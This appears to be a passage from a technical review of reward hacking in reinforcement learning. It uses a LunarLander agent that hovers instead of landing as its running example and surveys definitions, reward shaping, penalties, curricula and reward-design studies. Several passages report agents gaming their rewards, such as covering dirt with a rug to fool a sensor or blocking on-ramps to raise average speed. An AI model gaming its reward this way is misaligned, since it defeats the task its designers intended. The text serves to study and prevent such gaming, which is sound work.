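- **Simplifications.** A proxy simplifies the true reward if it turns some differences in return into ties without reversing any. A third theorem gives the exact condition under which a finite set allows this. It is always possible if there are at least two policies and no two have the same true return, but it can be impossible when some returns are equal.

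The results for all policies hold because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two reward functions rank policies even slightly differently, a small change to a policy can raise its return under one and lower it under the other.

Hovering counts as reward hacking under this approach if the true reward is the success rate. Starting above the pad, an agent that tries to land and succeeds 20% of the time has an expected discounted return of −56, while a hovering agent has −17. Switching to hovering raises the proxy return but lowers the success rate from 20% to zero.

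It doesn't matter that landing reliably would earn more than either. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches a global or even a local optimum. The two-parameter lander that starts with a 2% success rate fits this description. In a million updates its return rises from −56 to −17, while the share of episodes in which it lands falls from one in a hundred to less than one in a million.

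The answer changes if the true reward also counts crashes. Suppose a landing is worth 1, a crash −1 and a hover 0. An agent that lands 20% of the time then has a true return of −0.6, so switching to hovering raises both its true return and its proxy return. The rewards are still hackable, because an agent with a success rate between 38% and 50% earns more proxy reward by trying to land but more true reward by hovering.

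Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so the label is little help in judging how likely a failure is. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) look for a pattern in which the true return first rises and then falls as the agent optimises the proxy harder. They measure the fall as the highest true return along the way minus the true return at full optimisation.

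They tested randomly generated rewards in small grid worlds, trees and random environments, and varied how strongly the agent optimised the proxy. The true return fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

In their geometric explanation, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the proxy and true directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy direction raises both returns until the path hits a face of the solid. The path then has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true return.

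This leads to a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two directions is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy direction)

Below this rate, the next step would reduce the return under at least one possible true reward within the angle θ. The rule provably avoids the fall if the environment has finitely many states and actions and θ is a correct upper bound. If the proxy return also rises more slowly with each unit of distance, the stopping point is the best possible for the worst-case true reward. In experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind of environment.

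Hovering under the standard reward doesn't fit this pattern. Karwowski and colleagues compute the best policy for each strength of optimisation, so their agents can't get stuck, and a fully optimised lander would land. They also found smaller falls in true reward when agents were more short-sighted, whereas short-sightedness gives a lander more reason to hover. Hovering would fit the pattern if the reward included a survival bonus above the crossover and the success rate rose before it fell.

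Early stopping would therefore be the wrong fix for a lander stuck in a hover. If training stops while the agent still crashes most of the time, it never learns to land.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that earlier definitions of reward hacking don't separate a reasonable proxy from an absurd one. Using the negative of the true reward as a proxy would lead to terrible behaviour, but nobody would call that hacking. They therefore judge a proxy against a *base policy*, which represents the behaviour the designer had in mind.

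A proxy is *correlated* if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy.

In one of their examples, self-driving cars join simulated traffic, and the proxy reward is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which speeds up the motorway and leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

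Whether hovering counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. If the base policy is a human pilot who usually lands, a hovering agent has a lower true return, so reward hacking has occurred. The standard reward is still not hackable, since its optimal policy lands. If the base policy is an untrained lander that always crashes, the answer depends on the true reward. If the true reward penalises crashes, hovering is an improvement and no hacking has occurred. If it counts only landings, it is always zero under the base policy, so the correlation is undefined and the definition doesn't apply.

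Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true return:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. The theorem assumes a correlated proxy and a new policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does.

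Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the new policy spends all its time in situations that make up 5% of the base policy's time, dividing its time among them in the same proportions as the base policy does. Then χ² is 1/0.05 − 1 = 19, and √((1 − *r*²)χ²) is 1.9. The proxy return has to rise by more than 1.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement.

The bound suggests training on the proxy return minus a penalty for a large χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments with five random seeds each. The smallest was a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The base policy had a true return of 5.9. Training on the proxy alone reduced this to 2.4, while training with the penalty raised it to 9.2.

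A penalty for departing from the base policy would also discourage a lander from hovering if the base policy were a pilot who lands. Hovering for the rest of the episode would earn less proxy reward than landing and differ greatly from what the pilot does.

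## Which changes to the reward or the training prevent it?

To stop a lander from hovering, a designer can change the reward or the way the agent trains. Designers often add rewards for promising behaviour, but agents can exploit these too. One kind of added reward provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of reward in 1999. The designer picks a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives every state a number, usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

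F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

According to their theorem, any policy that is best with this extra reward is also best without it, whichever potential the designer picks.

The proof is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out for an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

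Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and with the same weight. These terms cancel and leave

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions can't affect Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

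Grześ shows why the potential must be zero when an episode ends. Suppose an agent can finish in one state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or in another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward makes the first ending worth 990 and the second about 110, so the agent picks the first even though the second has the higher original reward.

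Grześ also requires a zero potential when a time limit cuts the episode off. This is right if the return stops at the limit. If the program instead adds the expected later return at the limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, it should keep the ordinary potential, because the later extra rewards will cancel it.

The cancellation also removes profitable loops. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly. Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with a potential of 10 while the agent touches the ball and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. Touching the ball then earns 9.9 points. Letting go one step later loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9.9, so the agent gains nothing from the loop.

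A designer could also give the bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but may still change which behaviour is best.

The original theorem covers a fixed potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods, many of which revise the extra reward during training. It finds that nobody has settled how fast this reward can change without making learning unstable.

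### Why the hovering optimum survives

Potential-based shaping doesn't remove a local optimum by itself. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that it leaves each action's advantage unchanged. The extra reward lowers both the expected return after any action in state s and the average return from s by Φ(s), so the difference between them, which is the action's advantage, stays the same. Since the policy gradient depends on the rewards only through the advantages, an agent with exact gradients would learn exactly as it would without shaping.

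Shaping can still help an agent whose estimates are poor. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two agents that learn a table of values, one for each action in each state. One agent received the extra reward, while the other instead started with Φ added to every value in its table. Given the same experience, the two made identical updates and chose their actions with the same probabilities.

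The potential therefore gives the agent's estimates a head start. If a lander's critic has not been trained on any landings, a potential that rises as the lander gets close to landing could help, because the agent would receive some of the credit for a good descent before it lands.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that shaping with a poor potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from useful states. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) studies agents that explore by occasionally acting at random. Its measure of how efficiently they explore is the same with or without shaping, which the paper notes may seem surprising given how well shaping works in practice.

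Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the choice of potential can affect how reliably agents learn. They trained DQN agents on the version of Mountain Car that subtracts a point at every step. They used the car's speed as the potential and added various constants to it everywhere except at the end of an episode. By the theorem, none of these constants changes the best policy. But averaged over ten runs per setting, agents learned to reach the flag reliably with only two of the settings.

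Reward shaping can teach the wrong behavior even when it is applied correctly. In one grid world that subtracted a point per step, the constant added to the shaping potential suited ordinary steps but made the potential strongly negative. Resetting the potential to zero at the time limit then gave the agent a large reward wherever it was. Some runs learned the task very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

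### How LunarLander departs from the theorem

The reward in *lunar_lander.py* looks like potential-based shaping but differs from it in two ways. First, it uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without γ. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) stresses that γ must be the discount factor the agent itself uses. That number belongs to the training program, so the environment's code can't include it unless someone passes it in. The effect of leaving it out is easy to separate:

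Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the safe extra reward, but the last term changes the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, it adds 1% of the potential at every step. A lander therefore loses 1.41 points per step at its starting height, where the potential is −141, and 0.10 just above the pad, where it is −10. Leaving out γ thus penalises hovering, and far from the pad this penalty is much larger than the fuel penalty.

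Second, the code replaces the last reward with +100 or −100, so the potential never returns to zero. A lander resting on the pad has a potential of +20, and correct shaping would take those 20 points back on the last step. A lander in free fall has a potential of −183 when it hits the ground, and correct shaping would give it 183 points.

If a designer corrected both departures, every return from a hover just above the pad would equal the unshaped return plus 10 points. A landing would be worth +100, a crash −90 and hovering forever −7. Trying to land would then have a higher expected return than hovering only above a success rate of 83/190, or about 44%, instead of 38%. The correction would make hovering slightly more attractive because the agent would no longer keep the points for leg contact and for the last bit of distance.

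Hovering would also look better from one step to the next. Müller and Kudenko point out that when the potential is negative, correct shaping gives a positive reward even for small steps in the wrong direction. It also rewards standing still. A lander hovering at its starting height would receive 1.41 points per step from the shaping and lose 0.17 for fuel, a net gain of 1.24 points.

Wiewiora writes that shaping never gives an agent a net benefit for going through a cycle of states. With a discount factor below 1 and a negative potential, this is true of the whole episode but not of the cycle alone. The hovering lander gradually collects the same 141 points that every policy eventually receives. The reward for hovering might mislead an agent with an untrained critic, but it would not mislead one with a well-trained critic.

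Adding 200 to the potential in every state except the last would make hovering lose points again, but the final step of a successful landing would then earn 100 − 220 = −120 points. Müller and Kudenko describe the same trade-off, in which a constant that corrects the ordinary steps can distort the rewards for ending the episode.

### Penalties and bonuses

A designer can also change the task openly, by making hovering less rewarding or landing attempts more rewarding. The table compares some obvious changes for a lander above the pad with 900 steps left, using a discount factor of 0.99. Like the earlier calculation, it ignores the time a landing takes.

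| Change to the reward | Landing | Crash | Hovering on | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +120 | −100 | −17 | 38% |
| Shaping corrected to fit the theorem | +100 | −90 | −7 | 44% |
| Penalty of 100 at the time limit | +120 | −100 | −17 | 38% |
| Landing bonus raised from 100 to 200 | +220 | −100 | −17 | 26% |
| Time penalty of 0.3 per step | +120 | −100 | −47 | 24% |
| Crash penalty cut from 100 to 50 | +120 | −50 | −17 | 19% |
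| Time penalty of 0.83 per step | +120 | −100 | −100 | any |

Penalising the timeout has little effect at the start of a hover, even though it targets exactly the episodes that end in the air. With 900 steps left and a discount factor of 0.99, a 100-point penalty is worth only 100 × 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.01 points. It has some effect on an agent that can't observe the time, because that agent learns one average value for the whole hover. Averaged over 900 steps, the penalty is worth about 11 points, which would lower the threshold to about 33%.

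An agent that could observe the time would hover until it had just enough time left to land. It would then try to land, however poor its chances, because a timeout would lose as much as a crash. It would still waste most of each episode, but it would practise landing once per episode.

A time penalty works better because it applies immediately. With a penalty of 0.3 points per step, hovering forever loses 47 points instead of 17, and the threshold falls to 53/220, or about 24%. This can make training much faster. In the two-parameter model, an agent that initially succeeds in 2% of its attempts needs about 300,000 updates to escape from hovering, compared with about 340 million without the time penalty.

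A penalty above 0.83 points per step is too large, because hovering forever then loses more points than crashing, and an agent that can't yet land does best to crash at once. Its episodes would end early, and it would learn little about landing.

Halving the crash penalty lowers the threshold further than either the larger landing bonus or the time penalty of 0.3, without making a deliberate crash better than hovering. However, the trained agent will accept more risk. If wind reduced its chance of landing to 25%, it would still try to land, even though it could wait for a better moment. That may not matter in a simulator, but if the designer meant the original penalty to reflect how bad a crash is, halving it trains the agent on the wrong values.

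Raising the discount factor to 0.999 also removes most of the incentive to hover, without changing the reward. It makes sense to try this before rewriting the reward, provided the program handles the time limit correctly.

### Easier starts and curricula

A hovering lander rarely practises landing, so another approach is to start some episodes close to the ground. A lander that starts low and already falling has to brake immediately, so it gets practice even if its policy would otherwise avoid landing. Popov and colleagues used easier starting positions to teach Lego stacking, and Reda and colleagues started a robot in varied postures to teach it to walk.

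A *curriculum* extends this idea to a planned sequence of tasks. Chowdhury and Joshi (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing*, used PPO to land a simulated rocket in three dimensions. Training had three stages:

- **Approach (4 million steps).** The rocket starts 1,000 to 1,500 units from the pad and must reach a steady hover 300 units above it.
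- **Descent (2.5 million steps).** The rocket starts near the pad, falling faster, and must slow down and touch down softly.
- **Whole task (8 million steps).** The rocket starts far away again and must fly to the pad and land.

The first stage of Chowdhury and Joshi's training deliberately teaches the agent to hover. The second stage uses a different reward, so they replaced the critic and trained only the new one for 100,000 steps before updating the policy. To keep the agent from forgetting earlier skills, they took 15% of second-stage episodes and 20% of third-stage episodes from earlier stages.

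The finished policy landed in 99.98% of 100,000 test episodes. All 20 failures touched down gently but outside the pad, so none was a hover or a hard crash. An earlier controller by Chowdhury and others, trained without a curriculum, had a success rate of 68.31%.

The comparison can't show how much the curriculum contributed, because Chowdhury and Joshi also changed almost everything else. The new agent observes 29 numbers instead of 13, has twice as much fuel and trained for 14.5 million steps instead of 10 million. Its discount factor is 0.995, while the earlier controller had a discount factor of 0.85 and therefore a horizon of about seven decisions. The paper is inconsistent about where the earlier controller started in the test. In one passage it starts almost directly above the pad, but in another it fails because it can't cross the long distance.

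The new reward may have discouraged hovering, so an agent trained on it without a curriculum might not have hovered either. It penalises the rocket for each decision and for descending too slowly, so hovering above the pad forever would lose about 8 points before the final scaling. A good landing earns about 48, and a fairly gentle crash loses about 18. By the same arithmetic as for LunarLander, trying to land is better than hovering if it succeeds more than roughly 15% of the time.

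Chowdhury and Joshi acknowledge the gap and call for a comparison with PPO trained on the whole task from the start with similar resources, and for more random seeds. The 100,000 test episodes measure one policy precisely, but they don't show how often the same training would produce an equally good one.

Their other paper, *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), adds wind, gusts, sensor noise and delayed controls, and gradually makes the weather more severe during training. The policy landed in 96.656% of 100,000 episodes. Its success rate fell from 98.84% in calm conditions to 88.07% in the worst weather. They also say that separating the effects of the components would need controlled experiments.

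### Exploration, demonstrations and constraints

The experiments with entropy bonuses showed that adding randomness gives mixed results. Recordings of the intended behaviour show the agent a landing more directly, and a hand-written program already in LunarLander's source file could supply them.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) combined demonstrations with a penalty for known exploits. The agent should carry four patches of dirt to a bin in a five-by-five grid, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. It can therefore score just as well by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking it up and never delivering it.

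A DQN agent trained on the sensor's score for 500 episodes covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt, and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Covering a patch raises the sensor's score by only 1, so doing it now lowered the total reward. After 800 episodes, the new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches.

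The penalty fits this environment unusually well. Let the cost be the number of patches the agent covers, plus one if it ends the episode still carrying dirt. Osei proves that in every episode

gain in sensor score = patches delivered + cost

so the cost measures exactly how far the score overstates the work done. If a program stopped the agent from ever exceeding a cost of K, the number of deliveries could never fall more than K below the gain in score. Osei's experiments used the penalty and did not test such a hard limit.

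Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated the gaming, but her figures show that one exploit remained. The new agent had a cost of 1 although it covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode holding a patch it never delivered. Discounting may explain this, because picking up dirt earns a point at once, while the penalty for keeping it comes on the last step. With her discount factor of 0.95, that penalty is worth less than 1 point whenever more than 13 steps remain. A penalty at the lander's time limit is weak for the same reason.

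The experiment was also limited to a single layout, and the new agent trained for longer than the old one. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations. These clearly mattered, because in an earlier version the program gradually overwrote them and the agent's deliveries fell back towards zero. The results therefore can't show what the penalty would have achieved alone.

A lander sometimes has to hover, and hovering for a few seconds is harmless, so the obvious constraint is a limit on time in the air rather than a ban on hovering. Enforcing this limit with a fixed penalty is the same as using the time penalty in the table, so it has the same upper bound of 0.83.

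### Teaching velocities instead of rewards

Yang's *prescriptive policy learning* avoids the problem of distant rewards by not using a return at all. The designer writes formulas for the recommended vertical, horizontal and angular velocity in each state. If v is one of the lander's velocities before an action, v′ the same velocity afterwards and v* the recommended value, the action scores

½(v* − v)² − ½(v* − v′)²

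The score is positive if the action brings the velocity closer to the recommendation. The method scales the scores for the three velocities, adds them, and uses the total in place of the advantage in a policy-gradient update. It scores each action only by its immediate effect, so the agent never has to weigh a possible crash against a distant landing bonus. Hovering also scores badly from the start, because the recommended descent is never slower than 0.8 metres per second.

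At that speed, a lander would reach the ground from its starting height in about 12 of the episode's 20 seconds. A slow recommended descent therefore can't be the only reason some of these agents timed out in the air when there was wind.

Yang tested each finished policy on 200 episodes. The table gives each method's average success rate and the standard deviation across its ten random seeds.

| Method | Without wind | With wind |
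|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive policy learning | 100.0% ± 0.2 | 84.6% ± 3.0 |
| PPO, standard reward | 98.8% ± 1.5 | 81.2% ± 26.3 |
| DQN, standard reward | 57.2% ± 30.5 | 25.2% ± 28.0 |
| PPO, with Yang's scores as the reward | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |

PPO's 98.8% shows that good training settings can be enough without changing the reward. Yang took these settings from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection of tuned settings. But prescriptive policy learning was much faster, reaching a 90% success rate without wind after about 20,000 steps, compared with 520,000 for PPO.

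With wind, the two averages are close, but PPO's results varied much more. Two of its ten runs never reached 90% during training. Someone who trained PPO only once could reach either conclusion about whether it solves the windy task.

The last row is the most surprising, because PPO received the same guidance as the successful method but almost never landed. PPO used the scores as an ordinary reward, so it tried to maximise their discounted sum over the episode. Yang doesn't identify the cause of the failure.

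One possible cause is that the scores don't cancel out when the lander returns to an earlier state. The program recalculates the recommended velocity after every step. The lander loses no points when the recommendation moves away from its velocity, but it earns points for catching up again. Staying in the air could give it more chances to earn these points.

Yang's other tasks only partly support this explanation. PPO trained with the scores as its reward succeeded in at least 96% of episodes on an obstacle course, where the agent moves forward at a constant speed and can't prolong the episode by waiting. But it succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes in Reacher, where all episodes have the same length, so an incentive to prolong the episode can't be the whole cause.

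Prescriptive policy learning also requires more knowledge from the designer than a reward does. A designer who can write down safe velocities for every height and tilt is close to having a landing program. Yang tested this objection in Reacher by turning the recommended velocities directly into a controller, with no learning. On the standard arm, the controller succeeded every time, so learning added nothing. When gravity pulled on the arm, the controller reached the target in at most 69% of episodes, while the agent that learned from the same recommendations reached it in 99.3%.

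## How well do people design rewards, and what helps them?

Changing a reward means choosing numbers, such as a time penalty large enough to discourage hovering but too small to make crashing attractive. Experts often choose badly, even in tasks much simpler than landing. They seem to do better when they can see how well a reward ranks examples of good and bad behaviour. A program can also search for the numbers, but only if it has a sound measure of success.

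### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Designers usually write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. The resulting reward may suit one training method but work badly with others, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

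They tested this in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer sets four rewards, one for each state the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither.

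Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 combinations of these numbers with Q-learning, which keeps a table of the return it predicts for each action. They ranked the combinations by how long the agents went without hunger, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. When they compared the rankings from four learning algorithms on 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, a variant of DQN averaged about 46 steps per episode without hunger, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, averaged almost none.

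The low correlations may exaggerate the problem. If many of the rewards work badly in every setting, their ranking is mostly due to chance. Changing the discount factor also changes which policy is best, as it did in Swimmer, so some of the differences aren't caused by the learning algorithm. The most extreme reversals are stronger evidence because Booth and colleagues confirmed them with 30 to 1,000 new training runs per setting.

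### Judging each state by how good it looks

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for the same task. Each had an hour to choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. 83% of the rewards were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners. Almost everyone added rewards for intermediate progress, although all the available algorithms could learn from a reward of one point for each step without hunger.

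The study also found overfitting in 15 of the 22 people (68%) who could be tested for it. Each of the 15 had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. An improvement of only about four steps per episode was enough to count. Someone who picked at random from four rewards would often fail this test too, so the 68% doesn't show that trial and error made the rewards worse.

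The cause of the incorrect rewards is clearer. Most participants (83%) scored each situation by how good it looked, without considering the total reward an agent would collect over time. One reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1.0), followed by only hungry (0.3), only thirsty (−0.35), and both (−1.0). Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible.

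By a rough estimate, the agent loses more reward by going to the food than it gains. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in this participant's grid. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 points per step. If it walks to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, and gains an extra 0.7 points on each, or 7 in total. It then has to walk back hungry and thirsty for nine steps, losing 1.3 points per step compared with drinking, or about 12 in total. The agent therefore stays at the water, much as a lander with a large survival bonus stays in the air.

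Only 30% of participants mentioned rewards adding up. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

### Comparing whole episodes

A designer can catch such mistakes by comparing the returns of whole episodes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the record of one episode. Someone who knows the task looks at pairs of trajectories and decides which of each pair is better. The designer then computes the returns and counts how often they agree with that person:

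σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's preferences and the returns agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person had a preference, and Y is the number with different returns where the person had none. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

A person might rank four lander flights, from best to worst, as a landing, a hover just above the pad, a hover at the starting height and a free fall that ends in a crash. Without discounting, their returns are about +230, −40, −172 and −140, so the crash has a higher return than the hover at the starting height. Five of the six pairs agree with the person's ranking and one disagrees, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.99, the free fall has the lowest return,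 all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1.

A perfect coefficient doesn't mean that an agent will learn the task, because the coefficient can reveal a reward that ranks behaviours wrongly but not a local optimum. For example, at a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that lands on one attempt in three still gets a higher expected return by hovering.

The coefficient also depends on how a reward ranks failures. A reward of 1 for landing and 0 for anything else describes the intended task exactly, but it gives the three failed flights the same return, so its coefficient is 3/√(6 × 3), or about 0.71.

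The choice of trajectories also matters, because a set without hovering flights can't show whether hovering scores too well. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different behaviours. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

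In the first test, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents in 65% of choices without the coefficient and 93% with it.

### Eleven practitioners and a lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tried the coefficient on a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to set the reward for the continuous version of LunarLander. One author had compared 148 pairs of flights, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. When both flights failed, this author preferred a quick crash to a long hover that ended in a crash.

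The participants set eight weights. Four applied to changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, two to the use of the main and side engines, and two to landing safely and crashing. After each adjustment, everyone saw the flights' new returns. Six participants also saw the coefficient, but the five in the control group did not.

Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each final reward and counted a flight as a success if at least one leg touched the pad. The average success rate was 63% for participants who had seen the coefficient and 20% for the control group (p = 0.042). Those who had seen it also reported about 30% less workload, though they still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 in the control group.

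The averages depend on very few people. In the control group, one reward produced a success rate of 99% and the other four produced 0%. In the group with the coefficient, the rates were 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17% and 0%. If one more person in the control group had written a perfect reward, the p-value would have been about 0.2. The test was also one-sided, meaning it tested only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. The study is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is.

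Two participants, one in each group, gave the distance term the wrong sign, so the agent earned points for moving away from the pad. Neither reward produced any successful landings. A participant in the control group gave the agent 1 point per step for using the main engine, 5 for using a side engine and 100 for landing. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering with both engines on could be worth up to 600 points, so the best policy was to stay in the air. The designer might have noticed the problem from this reward's coefficient, which was 0.24, the lowest in the study.

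The coefficient is less useful for telling similar rewards apart. Two participants chose 10 points for landing, −10 for crashing and 1 for each leg on the ground. One of them also subtracted 0.1 points for each use of an engine and penalised tilt more heavily. That reward had the higher coefficient, 0.68 against 0.62, but agents trained on it never reached the pad, while agents trained on the other always did.

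Since adjusting weights by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also let a program do it. Their *Soft-TAC* method replaces the count of agreements with a smooth function that gradient methods can increase:

average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α sets how sharply the function responds. The tanh function levels off, so a few mislabelled pairs have little influence.

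Rewards learned from the 148 pairs of lander flights led to a success rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the usual way of learning from preferences and 100% for the standard reward. With ten runs each, the difference between 70% and 50% could easily be chance (p = 0.29). In Hopper, agents trained with Soft-TAC scored about 1,010 and those trained the usual way about 990, while agents trained on the true reward scored 2,540. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode would score about 1,000, so some of the agents trained with the two preference-learning methods may not have been hopping.

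### Checks before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, most of which a designer can make without training an agent.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Extra rewards for promising behaviour, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Order of preference | The worse of two episodes has the higher return |
| Indifference point | The reward favours risks that people would refuse |
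| Loopholes | Trained agents repeat an unwanted behaviour that raises the return |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well |
| Incomplete description | The designer leaves out details such as the discount factor or the rules for ending an episode |

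Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while the others are only warnings.

LunarLander's reward fails the check on order of preference. Without discounting, which is how Knox and colleagues calculate returns, a lander that flies down in 100 steps and crashes gets about +14, while one that flies down and hovers gets about −40. A person would prefer the hover because the spacecraft stays intact. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in seven of the nine self-driving rewards they could test, where a car that crashed halfway through its journey scored more than one that stayed parked.

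For the standard lander with a discount factor of 0.99, the indifference point between hovering and trying to land is a success rate of 38%. The same calculation can be applied to the two similar rewards in the lander study. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of an engine, hovering forever loses about 6 points, so trying to land is worthwhile above a success rate of about 20%. Without the penalty, hovering loses nothing and the threshold is about 45%. The reward without the penalty gives an unskilled agent more reason to hover, yet it was the one that trained successful landers. The calculation shows which risks are worth taking under a reward, but it can't predict what an agent will learn.

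Knox and colleagues also discuss the opposite danger, that a realistic penalty for collisions may leave a learning car in "a conservative local optimum of not moving". They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. For the lander, a designer could start with a crash penalty of 50, which lowers the threshold to 19%, and finish training with the intended penalty of 100 once the agent lands reliably.

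*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that such checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. The objection is weaker for small control tasks, where a few typical episodes cover most of what an agent might do.

### Tuning the reward and the algorithm together

If a good reward depends on the algorithm's settings, it makes sense to search for both at once. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) used a search program that repeatedly picks reward weights and settings, trains an agent and measures how well it does the task. The agent never receives this measure as a reward. For LunarLander the measure was landing time, so a lander that hovered would score badly.

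With standard reward weights and settings, PPO took a median of 273 steps to land. Tuning only the settings reduced this to 265, tuning only the weights raised it to 287, and tuning both reduced it to 234. With soft actor-critic, tuning only the weights was as good as tuning both. Each PPO search used as much computation as 133 full training runs.

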